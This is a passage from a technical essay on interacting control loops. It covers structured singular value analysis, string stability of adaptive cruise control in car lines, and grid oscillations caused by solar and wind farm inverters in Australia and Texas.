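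How much the margin shrinks also depends on the relative speed of the loops. NASA gives an example with two controllers in a cascade, where an outer controller sets the target for a faster inner one. When the inner loop is six times as fast, the system tolerates a lag of 63 or 64 degrees at either of two places alone, but only 46 degrees at both together. When the inner loop is only twice as fast, the system tolerates 43 or 34 degrees at one place alone and 21 degrees at both together.

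The lecture's rule of thumb is that a system should stay stable when every lever's gain is independently halved or doubled. Large systems often cannot meet this standard, according to the lecture, because joint margins tend to shrink as levers are added.

### The structured singular value

To avoid searching through combinations, engineers can calculate the smallest set of simultaneous errors that brings the system to the edge of instability. A set's size is the size of its largest error. The structured singular value, µ, is 1 divided by that size, so a µ of 10 means that simultaneous errors of 10% can destabilise the system. Doyle introduced µ in 1982. In the same journal issue, M. Safonov proposed using the size itself, which *Multivariable Feedback Control* describes as more natural in many respects.

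For the satellite, the calculation starts from a table $T$ of how the two measured quantities respond to slow changes in their targets while both controllers are on:

$$T = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ -10 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{bmatrix} e_1 & 0 \\ 0 & e_2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The system reaches the edge of stability when $\det(I + T\Delta) = 0$. The determinant expands to $1+e_1+e_2+101e_1e_2$, the constant term from before. The smallest errors that make it zero have size $1/\sqrt{101}$, so µ is $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10. The full calculation repeats this at every frequency and allows errors in timing as well as in strength.

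"Structured" refers to the zeros in $\Delta$, which mean that each lever has its own error and a command to one lever never moves another. Ignoring these zeros can make a safe system look unsafe. The book gives the example of a distillation column whose controllers would be unstable if a command to one lever could also move another, but are stable for all the errors its valves could realistically have.

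The book also proves that µ for several errors together is at least as large as µ for any of them alone. Testing one error at a time can therefore overstate the margin but never understate it. Computing µ exactly is difficult, but efficient algorithms can put upper and lower bounds on it. The upper bound is exact for up to three separate errors that may vary in strength and timing. For four or more, it is usually within a few per cent of the true value, and the worst known case, according to the book, was about 15% too high.

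Even a good joint stability margin doesn't guarantee safety. In another of the book's distillation examples, one central controller sets both levers and cancels the coupling by calculation. This system stays stable when both lever gains are wrong by up to 100%, in any combination. But with one gain 20% too high and the other 20% too low, a request to raise the first quantity by 1 and leave the second alone sends both to about 2.5 before they settle. The system would break an operating limit of 2 while remaining stable. Engineers can check for this by including the limit in the µ calculation as though it were one more error.

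### How strongly each agent may respond

The satellite's designer knew about the coupling but got two gains slightly wrong, whereas an engineer who tunes each agent alone leaves the coupling out. Grosdidier and his adviser, Manfred Morari, therefore treated the coupling as the error and used µ to calculate how large a response each loop can have before the coupling might destabilise the whole system.

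Let $t_1$ be the response of loop 1 when it runs alone. If its target swings up and down, $t_1$ is the size of the resulting swing in $y_1$ divided by the size of the target's swing. A value of 1 means that the quantity follows its target fully, and a higher value means that it overshoots. The response also has a timing, which changes with the speed of the swing. For two loops, the complete system reaches the edge of instability when

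$$\kappa\, t_1 t_2 = 1, \qquad \kappa = \frac{g_{12}g_{21}}{g_{11}g_{22}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the fraction from the relative gain formula. If both responses are always smaller than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\kappa|}}$$

then $\kappa t_1t_2$ can never reach 1, and the system is stable. This is the µ interaction measure for two loops. It assumes that the plant is stable without control and that each loop is stable alone. It is closely related to the small-gain theorem, by which a loop is stable if every signal shrinks on its way round.

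For more loops, Grosdidier divides each side effect by the intended effect of the same lever and puts the results in a table $E$, with zeros for the intended effects. The limit on every loop is then $1/\mu(E)$. An engineer can tune each controller without knowing how the others are tuned, provided they all stay within this limit.

In the two-lever plant that ran away at every setting, $\kappa$ is 2 and the limit is 0.71. A loop with integral action has a response of 1 to very slow changes, whatever its tuning, and this response exceeds the limit. Swapping the levers changes $\kappa$ to 0.5 and raises the limit to 1.41, which allows integral action and some overshoot.

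### A cautious guarantee

Suppose both controllers in the swapped arrangement have a gain of 1. Lever 2 acts on $y_1$ with a gain of 2, so the responses of the two loops running alone are

$$t_1 = \frac{2}{s^2+s+2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{1}{s^2+s+1}$$

These responses peak at 1.51 and 1.15. Since 1.51 is above the limit of 1.41, the system fails the test, even though the equation for the swapped arrangement showed that it is stable at every positive gain. Reducing both gains to 0.5 lowers the peaks to 1.15 and 1, so the system passes. The highest gain that passes is about 0.85.

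The test is this cautious partly because it gives both loops the same limit. Instability requires the product of the two responses to reach 2, but the product of their peaks is only 1.75. Limits of 1.6 for the first loop and 1.25 for the second would also guarantee stability, and the system meets both. Grosdidier generalizes this with weights, which tighten the limit on some loops to relax it on others. In a distillation column with four loops, three slow loops allowed the fourth to have a response time of 2 minutes, compared with about 10 under a common limit.

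The test also ignores timing. The two loops peak at different frequencies, and a returning correction does harm only if it arrives at the wrong moment. In one of Grosdidier's examples, the direct pairing has a $\kappa$ of −2, so its limit is 0.71, the same as the runaway plant's. The reverse pairing has a limit of 1.41, but its levers act slowly and with long delays. In simulation, the direct pairing was stable and responded better. The measure gives this plant the same score as the runaway one because it discards the sign of $\kappa$, which the relative gain keeps.

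A failed test is therefore not a reason to reject a design, but a pass is a guarantee, and it covers cases that the relative gain misses. Hovd and Skogestad (1992), in *Simple Frequency-dependent Tools for Control System Analysis, Structure Selection and Design*, describe a plant with three loops whose relative gains are all exactly 1. They tuned each controller with a standard recipe. Each loop was stable alone, but together the loops were unstable, and the controllers' gains had to be reduced by a factor of 125 to make the system stable.

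For that pairing, *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives a µ of 8.84, so no loop may have a response above 0.11. Another pairing has a µ of only 1.25, even though its relative gains of 5 look worse. This second pairing allowed control about five times as fast, although control was very slow with both. The four-loop mixing process with the perfect relative gain array also fails clearly, with a µ of 10.9.

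Passing the test may require slow control. In Grosdidier's distillation column, only one way of assigning a separate lever to each quantity allowed integral action, and the test then required loop response times of roughly 10 minutes or more. With every loop set to 15 minutes, the column was stable, but changing one target still pushed the other quantities well away from their targets. Slowing all the loops to 45 minutes improved the response to one of the target changes he tried, but not to another.

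## Disturbances that grow along a line of stable agents

In every failure so far, an agent's corrections affected it in turn through the other agents. This doesn't happen in a line of cars on adaptive cruise control, which measures the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed, usually by radar, and works the accelerator and brakes to keep a chosen gap. Each car reacts to the one in front but has no effect on it, so the coupling is one-way and every relative gain is 1. If each car is stable behind a steady leader, a line of any length is stable too. But a small slowdown at the front can still grow from car to car until one further back breaks a safety limit.

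Suppose the lead car of a line travelling at 50 mph briefly slows by 6 mph, and each follower slows 1.2 times as much as the car ahead. By the seventh follower, the drop in speed has grown by a factor of $1.2^7$, or about 3.6, to more than 21 mph, and the twelfth follower would stop completely.

| Amplification per car | Dip of the 7th follower | Dip of the 20th follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 mph | 0.7 mph |
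| 1.0065 | 6.3 mph | 6.8 mph |
| 1.1 | 11.7 mph | 40 mph |
| 1.2 | 21.5 mph | car stops |

The value of 1.0065 comes from *NOVA* (2026), which uses a computer search to find formulas for how drivers follow one another. The value applies to speed swings lasting 90 seconds, which are typical of jams that form without an obvious cause. Growth this slow is harmless in a line of 20 cars, so the size of the amplification matters as much as whether it occurs.

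### The condition for string stability

A line is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass along it. To test this, imagine that the car ahead speeds up and slows down gently at a frequency $\omega$. The follower's speed then swings at the same frequency, and $|\Gamma(j\omega)|$ is the size of its swing divided by the size of the swing ahead. The line is string stable if

$$|\Gamma(j\omega)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega$$

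*Integrated Longitudinal and Lateral Control for High-Speed Platooning of Articulated Vehicles* (2026) applies the same limit to the spacing errors in a simulated line of three vehicles. A follower that keeps its gap must eventually match the speed of the car ahead, so the ratio is always 1 for very slow swings, and any amplification happens at faster ones.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, fitted a simple model to cars on the American market. If $v$ is the follower's speed, $v_a$ the speed of the car ahead and $d$ the gap between them, then without sensor delay the follower accelerates at the rate

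$$\dot{v} = k_1(d - d_0 - hv) + k_2(v_a - v)$$

The first term corrects the gap and the second corrects the difference in speed. The target gap is a fixed distance $d_0$ plus the distance the car covers in $h$ seconds, so it grows with speed. Engineers call $h$ the time gap. The ratio of the two speeds is

$$\Gamma(s) = \frac{k_2s + k_1}{s^2 + (k_1h + k_2)s + k_1}$$

Setting the denominator to zero shows that the follower's own errors die out for all positive values of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $h$. A longer line only repeats the same solutions, which is why it is stable too. String stability requires more:

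$$k_1h^2 + 2k_2h \ge 2$$

A car that tries to keep a fixed distance has $h = 0$, so the left side is zero and the condition fails however the car is tuned. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reports that researchers ruled out fixed distances for this reason in the mid-1990s, and that most commercial systems now keep a constant time gap. If the car reacts only to its gap ($k_2 = 0$), the condition reduces to a rule given in the same paper, that the time gap must be at least twice the car's response time. A sensor delay of $\tau$ seconds makes the condition harder to meet by raising the right side from 2 to $2 + 2\tau(k_1h + k_2)$.

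A disturbance grows when a car has to regain lost following distance. In Gunter and colleagues' model of a full-size sedan at its shortest following setting, the time gap is 0.82 seconds and the sensor delay is 0.95 seconds. If the car ahead suddenly slows by 6 mph, or 2.7 metres a second, the sedan's target gap shrinks by 2.2 metres. But the actual gap shrinks by 2.5 metres before the sedan starts to brake, and by more while it is braking. To reopen the gap, the sedan has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while, so the car behind it has to respond to a larger drop in speed.

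Behind a steady leader, the model of this sedan remains stable until the sensor delay exceeds nine seconds, which is a very large margin. Yet it amplifies swings lasting about 35 seconds by a factor of 1.28.

### Road tests of commercial systems

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 cars from two manufacturers, six with combustion engines and one hybrid. They drove more than 1,200 miles, mostly with one test car following a lead car through a planned series of speed changes. The model fitted to each car was string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting.

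They then checked the result with a real line of cars. A computer-controlled car led seven identical sedans, all using adaptive cruise control at the shortest gap setting. Once the line was steady at 50 mph, the lead car braked quickly to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the car ahead, and the 6 mph dip grew to 25 mph, an average amplification of about 1.23 per car. The last car fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over. The model had predicted a dip of only 21 mph.

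Nobody crashed, and the last car broke only a limit of its cruise control. But the system handed control back to the driver during the hardest braking in the line. In simulations of the other models, the worst line failed once it had more than four cars, while the hybrid's lasted to 15. Some of these simulations ended with two cars touching, although they left out the emergency braking systems that real cars have.

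For *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2019), Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven cars with adaptive cruise control and lane centring for almost 500 km in ordinary traffic. Korbmacher and colleagues report that lines longer than three or four cars became so unstable that swings in speed created a risk of collision.

Korbmacher and colleagues blame manufacturers for prioritising comfort. A slow, soft response is comfortable for the people in the car but causes harder braking further back. Testing a car for its own passengers' comfort would therefore favour the behaviour that makes the line worse. A two-car test can still detect the problem if it measures how large the follower's speed changes are compared with the leader's. Gunter and colleagues used such tests to predict what happened in the longer line.

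Human drivers also amplify disturbances. Gunter and colleagues did not compare their cars with human drivers and acknowledged that the automated systems might still do better. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial systems often do worse.

### Whether newer cars still amplify disturbances

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving*, tested three electric cars, a 2024 Ford Mustang Mach-E and two 2023 Kia Niros, behind a combustion car on a straight road in Georgia. All three used adaptive cruise control, and the lead car repeatedly changed its speed by 5 or 10 mph. The researchers compared two braking modes in four speed patterns, and in all eight combinations the third car's speed varied more than the second's, and the fourth's more than the third's. The variation grew by 15% to 121% from the second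 car to the fourth.

Electric motors may help because they start braking sooner. Zhu and colleagues found that speeds usually varied less when the cars were in one-pedal mode, in which the motor brakes as soon as the accelerator is released. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, also found that electric cars drove more smoothly than combustion cars and had over 85% fewer critical safety events. But they split each line into pairs of cars, so their results describe how individual cars follow rather than how a disturbance grows along the line.

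*Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports on three cars with advanced driver assistance that were driven for about 3,000 km in Germany in November 2023. One car never settled to a steady speed behind a leader travelling at constant speed. Its speed rose and fell by about 0.9 metres a second every 27 seconds, and the car behind it did not damp the swing. The fault would be easy to overlook in one car because it raised estimated fuel consumption by only 1%. But in simulations where the lead car had this fault, typical accelerations rose by 50% in a line of five cars and by 111% in a line of 20. Donà and colleagues caution that real cars may not respond to small speed changes that the simulated cars followed.

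The result from the 2018 models therefore still holds for at least some cars built in 2023 and 2024, though three electric cars are too few to represent the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, regulators have also adopted an amendment to the UN regulation on driver assistance whose aims include maintaining string stability.

### Stable lines that are too long to be safe

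Because a finite line of these cars is stable, a bounded dip at the front causes only a bounded dip in each follower. But the bound is larger for each car further back, and a safety limit is the same for all of them. If each car amplifies a dip by a factor $g$, a dip of size $D$ at the front reaches a limit $L$ at about car number

$$n = \frac{\ln(L/D)}{\ln g}$$

If each follower multiplies the dip in speed by 1.2, a 6 mph dip exceeds the 25 mph limit at the eighth follower. Halving the first dip delays this by only about four cars, and even a 1 mph dip would exceed the limit at the eighteenth. A test with three followers would show dips of about 7, 9 and 10 mph, which may all be acceptable. The safety of the line therefore depends on its length, which no individual car measures.

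One response is to limit the length of the line. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) accepts some growth in exchange for small gaps, then simulates 30 identical vehicles to find where the growth reaches a physical or safety limit. A length limit could work for an organised convoy, but on a public road nobody controls how many cars with the same weakness follow one another. A rule that guarantees a safe distance could prevent a collision in such a line, even if the dips kept growing.

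### Longer gaps and communication

A longer time gap lets a car lose more of its following distance before it has to recover any. Korbmacher and colleagues report that in OpenACC, a public database of driving experiments, short gap settings led to unstable lines and longer ones promoted string stability. In Gunter and colleagues' tests, even the longest settings did not achieve string stability, although they slowed the growth of disturbances for most models. In the sedan, the longest setting raised the time gap to 2.05 seconds but also weakened the controller's response to gap and speed errors. If the response had stayed as strong as it was at the shortest setting, the model would have needed a time gap of about 3.5 seconds for string stability.

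Such a gap would greatly reduce the capacity of a road. In *Unlocking Potential Capacity Benefits of Electric Vehicles (EVs) with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Lapardhaja, Yagantekin and colleagues measured a headway as short as 1.23 seconds from the front of one car to the front of the next, which would let one lane carry up to 2,931 cars an hour. With a 3.5-second gap between cars, the limit would be about 1,030 even if the cars had no length.

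Communication reduces the gap a car needs. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, cars send each other their speed and acceleration by radio, so a follower can start braking before its own sensors detect a change in the gap. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Milanés and Shladover in which a line of four cars was string unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control but string stable with the cooperative version. In earlier tests, communication allowed time gaps of 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for the ordinary system.

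Even when cars communicate, disturbances can grow along the line if the cars follow too closely. In the simulations of *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), this happened at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds. Communication also requires compatible equipment in neighbouring cars, and one design that Korbmacher and colleagues review is string stable only if the clocks in all the cars' radios are synchronised. They consider its widespread introduction in the near future uncertain.

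### Cars that damp traffic waves

Not every car has to change, because the amplifications along a line multiply. One car that passes on only a third of a swing can offset six cars that each amplify it by 1.2. The swing still grows among the six, but the damping car keeps the enlarged swing from reaching the cars behind it.

Researchers first tested this idea on circular tracks, where the first car follows the last. A disturbance that grows as it travels around the ring returns to its source larger than it began, so a string-unstable line becomes an unstable system if the ring is long enough. In a 2008 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, 22 human drivers started in a uniform flow on such a track, and small variations in their driving produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

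Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment with 21 cars. Waves formed while people drove all the cars. Traffic became noticeably smoother when one car, about 5% of the total, switched to automatic control with a long time gap. A ring favours this method because no other traffic can enter the gap and every wave has to pass the controlled car.

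The largest test of learned controllers took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 in Nashville. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), Jang and colleagues equipped 100 cars in ordinary traffic with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. Korbmacher and colleagues report that the controllers improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves, but they give no figure for either effect.

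## Solar farms whose controls oscillated together

Solar farms at the end of the same power line all affect one another, unlike cars in a line, which have no effect on the car ahead. In the West Murray Zone, a remote part of the Australian grid, engineers have traced two oscillations to the controls of solar farms. One involved five farms and made the voltage rise and fall about 8 times a second. In the other, the voltage rose and fell about 17 times a second, and for more than two years engineers could not tell which farm was causing it.

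### How a solar farm reacts to the grid

Solar panels produce direct current. An inverter converts it to alternating current synchronized with the grid's voltage, which in Australia completes 50 cycles a second. According to *A Review of System Strength and Inertia in Renewable-Energy-Dominated Grids* (2025), nearly all of these inverters measure the grid voltage and track its timing with a control loop called a phase-locked loop. Other loops adjust the current. The inverter can also raise or lower the local voltage through reactive power, which flows back and forth between inverter and grid in every cycle without delivering energy. The farm therefore adjusts its current in response to a voltage that the current itself affects.

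A solar farm affects the voltage much more at the end of a long line than on a strong grid close to large conventional power stations, where the voltage barely responds to any one farm. Engineers measure grid strength by the short-circuit ratio, the power that a short circuit at the farm's connection point would draw divided by the farm's rated power. *Analysis of IBR-driven Oscillations in the Australian Grid* (Modi and Shah, 2025) describes a 200-megawatt plant that becomes unstable when this ratio falls below 3. If the ratio halves from 3 to 1.5, the same reactive-power correction by the plant changes the voltage twice as much.

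The same line also couples the farms. Suppose two farms each have a short line to the same substation, and one long line connects the substation to the rest of the grid. A little extra reactive power from one farm raises the voltage by 1 volt across its own short line and by 4 volts across the long one, so that farm measures a rise of 5 volts and its neighbour measures a rise of 4. If the long line were a quarter as long, the rises would be 2 and 1. What happened in the shower was determined by the product of the side effects divided by the product of the intended effects. For the farms, this fraction is 0.64 with the long line and 0.25 with the shorter one.

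Both values are below 1, so neither farm can reverse the lasting effect of the other's lever. The danger comes from delay, as in a shower with a long pipe. When the voltage swings several times a second, even a short delay matters. On a weak grid, neighbouring farms measure a late correction almost as strongly as the farm that made it does.

### Five farms after a line fault

The West Murray Zone covers north-west Victoria and south-west New South Wales. It has plenty of sun, few large power stations and long, sparse transmission lines. In 2019 the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid there, built a detailed model of both states' networks, including the fast reactions of each inverter. Badrzadeh and Emin explain in *System Strength* that simpler models can miss interactions between controllers.

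AEMO's *Power System Limitations in North Western Victoria* (2019) describes the model's prediction that a fault on a single line, with the rest of the network intact, would leave five solar farms in sustained oscillation. Grid operators must be ready for such a fault at any time, and the predicted swings were larger and longer than the rules allowed. Some of the problems arose only when several farms were running, because each farm's response to the fault worsened the others'.

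From September 2019, AEMO let the five farms run only half their inverters. Their combined capacity was 350 megawatts, according to PV Tech's *Constraints on Australian solar farms lifted following ‘mammoth’ industry effort*. On 30 November and 1 December, AEMO and the network companies switched real lines in the area and measured the oscillations the model had predicted. AEMO also postponed final approval of new plants there until it had a stable system to assess them against.

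AEMO's simulations compared several ways to stop the oscillations. Badrzadeh, in *Power system operation with high share of inverter-based resources*, gives the results:

| Change | Effect on the oscillations |
|---|---|
| Run fewer inverters | fell to acceptable levels |
| Cut output, even to zero, with every inverter running | almost none |
| Add synchronous condensers nearby | fell to acceptable levels |
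| Retune the inverters' controls | almost disappeared |

An inverter that delivers no power can still measure the voltage and adjust its current in response, so cutting the farm's output leaves every control loop running with much the same gain. Switching off half the inverters halves the farm's gain, because the farm then responds to a given change in voltage with half as much current. If heavy flows on the lines had caused the oscillations, cutting the output should have helped.

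Output does affect oscillations in some weak grids. ERCOT (2012), the grid operator for most of Texas, reported on a wind farm where a line outage had reduced the short-circuit ratio from 4 to 2. The farm's oscillations died out slowly when it produced 30 to 40 megawatts and grew when it produced more. The West Murray result is more informative in light of this case, because the same test could have shown the opposite.

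Retuning provides the strongest evidence that the controllers were a cause of the oscillations, since it leaves the lines, the panels and the number of inverters unchanged. The weak grid was also a cause. Synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that steady the voltage without generating power, reduced the oscillations without any change to the inverters. Badrzadeh explains that the original settings assumed a stronger grid than the farms had. This case shows that the farms made one another's oscillations worse, but it does not establish that each farm would have passed an individual test, because AEMO's 2019 report gives no results for each farm alone.

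All five farms used inverters made by the German company SMA, whose engineers developed new settings with AEMO. According to AEMO's *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020), the final checks included 12 tests of local generators and four tests across the wider network, all within five days. AEMO provisionally lifted the limits on 24 April 2020.

The cost of the restrictions is uncertain. AEMO's *PMU Cost Benefit Analysis for NSW region* (2022) gives it as A$17 million in one place and A$5 million to A$7 million in another. Both figures are the lost generation multiplied by the average cost of replacing it, and AEMO does not explain the difference. The document also gives the start of the restrictions as August 2019 in some passages and September in another. September is more likely, because pv magazine's *Australia's AEMO radically curtails output of five large solar farms*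 (2019) quotes an AEMO statement of 12 September that it would need to limit the farms.

AEMO's publications also disagree about when the oscillations began. A 2025 report dates them to 2018, after a nearby line was disconnected. AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations 2020-2021* (2023) instead reports that they first appeared in 2019, in simulations that showed 7 to 12 swings a second. Tests on the real network confirmed them later that year. If the 2023 account is right, simulations may have revealed the problem before anyone recorded it on the grid. However, pv magazine reported in September 2019 that voltage fluctuations had already been an issue for several weeks.

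### A second oscillation

On 20 August 2020, four months after the retuning, a wrongly set protection device disconnected a line in the zone. Within seconds the voltage began to swing about 19 times a second, and it kept doing so for half a minute. AEMO later recorded many more episodes at 15 to 20 swings a second, often without a disturbance to the network. The largest swing was 2.2% of the voltage from peak to peak, and one episode lasted 45 minutes. AEMO did not consider these oscillations an immediate threat, but warned that undamped oscillations could disconnect plants and damage equipment.

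Engineers tried to find the source by elimination. The oscillations continued after they switched a large voltage-control device to manual, and also occurred while a direct-current link to South Australia was out of service. On 11 August 2021, the oscillations stopped as the inverters at the Wemen solar farm switched off, which suggested that Wemen might be the source. But in three of the episodes that AEMO examined, the voltage oscillated even though Wemen had tripped or was producing nothing. The clocks at different farms did not agree closely enough for the measurements to show which farm had started first.

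AEMO's *Sub-synchronous oscillations in the West Murray Area* (2023) reported some correlation between the start of the oscillations and changes in sunlight. AEMO then worked with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) to examine the three farms where the oscillations had been largest.

### Testing each farm alone

They used impedance-based stability analysis. Impedance is how much voltage changes per unit of current at a given frequency. A power line's impedance depends on the wire, while an inverter's depends mainly on how its controller changes the current when the voltage moves. Engineers can therefore measure an inverter's impedance from outside, which helps because manufacturers supply models of their inverters without revealing the controls.

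Let $Z_i$ be the farm's impedance and $Z_g$ the impedance of the grid at its connection point. If a small ripple $v$ appears in the voltage, the farm changes its current by $v/Z_i$. This current flows through the grid and creates a new ripple of $-vZ_g/Z_i$. The behaviour therefore depends on the loop gain

$$L(s) = \frac{Z_g(s)}{Z_i(s)}$$

If $L = -1$ at some frequency, the new ripple matches the old one and the oscillation sustains itself. Engineers plot $L$ as a curve over a range of frequencies. Each point's distance from the origin gives the size of the returning ripple, and its angle gives the timing. If the farm is stable on an ideal grid and the grid is stable without the farm, the oscillation grows when the curve encircles −1 clockwise and dies out slowly when the curve passes close to −1 without encircling it. A weaker grid has a larger $Z_g$, which increases the loop gain. The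 real calculation uses two-by-two matrices instead of single numbers, because a ripple at one frequency also produces one at another.

AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025) starts by connecting a model of each farm to an ideal voltage source through a simulated line of adjustable strength. In weak sunlight, with each farm set to deliver more power than its panels could supply, all three had a lightly damped resonance at about 17 Hz. Each farm became unstable at a short-circuit ratio of 2.1. Farm 1 was stable at 4.1, and a stronger grid or more sunlight stabilized the other two as well.

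AEMO put the limit for all three farms at about 2.5 and found that the real grid was significantly stronger than that at each connection point. By this test, each farm should have been stable, but the simulated line contained no other inverters.

### Testing the farms together

The researchers then put all the farms into the model of the wider network and inserted a test device between farm 3 and everything else. They chose farm 3 because it had the weakest connection. The device adds a small voltage ripple at one frequency after another and records the response on both sides. This gives the farm's impedance and the grid's impedance at the farm's connection, which includes the effect of the other farms' controllers.

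The scan has to start from a stable system, so the researchers measured the grid while farm 3 was operating stably. They then combined this with their earlier measurement of farm 3 alone in weak sunlight. Scanning one farm alone took two to four hours for each operating condition, compared with two to four days in the full network.

With farms 1 and 2 in strong sunlight, the grid looked almost the same from farm 3 as it did with both of them disconnected. With both in weak sunlight, a new mode (a natural pattern of oscillation with its own frequency and damping) appeared at 23 cycles a second. This mode was well damped without farm 3. Connecting farm 3, also in weak sunlight, moved the mode to 17 cycles a second and made its damping slightly negative.

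The table shows how the damping at this frequency changed with the state of the other two farms. Farm 3 is in weak sunlight in every row.

| Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Damping |
|---|---|---|
| strong sunlight | strong sunlight | positive |
| disconnected | disconnected | barely positive |
| weak sunlight | disconnected | negative |
| disconnected | weak sunlight | uncertain |
| weak sunlight | weak sunlight | most negative |

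The uncertain entry comes from an inconsistency in AEMO's report. The text gives negative damping for this case, but the summary table lists the same medium risk as when both farms are disconnected.

Detailed simulations over time agreed with the main results. When farms 1 and 2 were in strong sunlight, a drop in sunlight at farm 3 caused a small oscillation that died out. When both were in weak sunlight, the system ran steadily until the same drop caused an oscillation that persisted.

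The results for farms 1 and 3 are the closest match to the case sought in this section. In Modi and Shah's summary, the mode is well damped when only farm 1 is in weak sunlight and still damped when only farm 3 is, but the damping is negative when both are.

AEMO explains this through the grid's impedance. In weak sunlight, the controls at farms 1 and 2 raise the impedance that farm 3 faces at around 23 cycles a second, which makes the grid weaker for farm 3 at that frequency. The short-circuit ratio does not show this because it measures the grid's strength only at the normal 50 cycles a second. A planner could therefore find the ratio at farm 3 adequate and miss the effect of the neighbours' controls.

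### One farm's share of the blame

AEMO found that the instability occurred only when farm 3 was running in weak sunlight. Farms 1 and 2 could make the damping worse, farm 1 more than farm 2, but removing either one would not have eliminated the risk.

Simulations also suggest that one plant could oscillate by itself. Modi and Shah report simulations of four plants, each connected alone to a grid of typical strength for the area. When the sunlight fell, one plant began an undamped oscillation at 18 swings a second, whether it had been producing full or half power. Two others swung but settled within a second, and the fourth did not swing. Modi and Shah identify the plants only by number, but the unstable one behaves much like farm 3.

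*Analysis, modelling and mitigation of sub-synchronous oscillations in a weak grid* (Farahani, Modi and colleagues, 2026) traces the root cause to a single plant. When clouds reduced the sunlight, the voltage on the direct-current side of the plant's inverters became unstable, and its very weak connection to the grid made this worse. That is hard to reconcile with AEMO's finding that the grid at all three farms was well above the strength at which they became unstable alone. Farm 3 was probably close to instability, sometimes became unstable on its own, and did so more easily when its neighbours were also in weak sunlight. An individual test could have revealed farm 3's instability if it had included falling sunlight at a realistic grid strength, but it would not have shown that farm 1, which was well damped, was making farm 3 less stable.

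Farm 3's owner, the inverter manufacturer, the local network company and AEMO therefore revised the farm's controls. Modi and Shah describe the change as an improvement to how the inverters manage their direct-current voltage. AEMO and NREL then repeated both tests. With the farm alone in weak sunlight, the resonance at 17 swings a second had disappeared. With all three farms connected in weak sunlight, which had been the worst case, the mode was much better damped and the simulated farm started up without a lasting oscillation.

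By July 2025 the new controls were working as expected on the real grid, and Farahani and colleagues report that the controls eliminated the oscillations. By AEMO's account, the repair did not remove the weakness in farms 1 and 2, so another new plant nearby or a weaker grid could expose it again. AEMO suggests scanning new plants in the wide-area model before they connect, which is a form of joint testing.

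### Wind turbines and a line with capacitors in Texas

The swings in West Murray stayed small, but an earlier event in Texas destroyed equipment in a fraction of a second. Long transmission lines often have series capacitors, which cancel part of the line's inductance (its tendency to resist changes in current) so that it can carry more power. An inductance and a capacitor together have a natural frequency at which energy moves back and forth between them. On a grid running at 60 cycles a second, it is

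$$f = 60\sqrt{c}$$

where $c$ is the fraction of the total inductance, measured by its effect at 60 cycles, that the capacitors cancel. For a line with half of its inductance cancelled, this gives about 42 cycles a second. Transformers and generators add inductance and lower the figure.

On 22 October 2009, a fallen wire caused a fault on a line in south Texas. Protection equipment disconnected the line within about a twentieth of a second, as intended. This left two wind farms, with about 300 turbines and a capacity of 485 megawatts, connected to the grid only through an 80-mile line with half of its inductance cancelled. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the incident in *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011).

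The turbines' controls reacted to the line's natural oscillation in a way that fed energy into it. Within 200 milliseconds, the voltage had passed 1.5 times normal and damaged the turbines. It reached about 1.95 times normal before equipment bypassed the capacitors, a second and a half after the line tripped.

Engineers already knew that such a line could make the heavy shaft of a conventional generator twist. Gross (2010), in *Sub-Synchronous Grid Conditions*, explains that this time the oscillation came from the turbines' electronic controls, and that wind developers had not usually included such effects in their models. The many controllers were interacting with capacitors, which are passive and cannot react or adapt, so this case is weaker evidence than West Murray for trouble between agents. But it shows how a protective device can act correctly and still leave other controllers connected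 to a network they were not tuned for.

The failure also left little time to intervene. Gross calculated that a protective device would have to recognise the oscillation in about 100 milliseconds to prevent damage. Engineers developed a new detector within months, but it took 170 milliseconds to respond when they tested it on the recording of the event.

ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers, lists an earlier event similar to the one in Texas. In 2007, a 100-megawatt wind plant in Minnesota was accidentally left connected only through a line with series capacitors. ERCOT's *South Texas SSR* (2018) describes later events that affected turbines from different manufacturers but caused no reported damage. Cheng's *Managing System Oscillations in the ERCOT System* explains that ERCOT now looks for combinations of line outages that would leave a plant connected this way. For each combination,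 ERCOT's engineers scan the plant and the network over a range of frequencies, then run detailed simulations of the combinations that fail the scan.

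## Protective actions that push another quantity past its limit

In Texas, equipment correctly disconnected a faulty line, which left two wind farms connected to a network that damaged their turbines. Protective actions can also trigger one another. An agent acts to protect the quantity it monitors and pushes a second, coupled quantity towards its limit. The second quantity's own protection then acts and makes matters worse.

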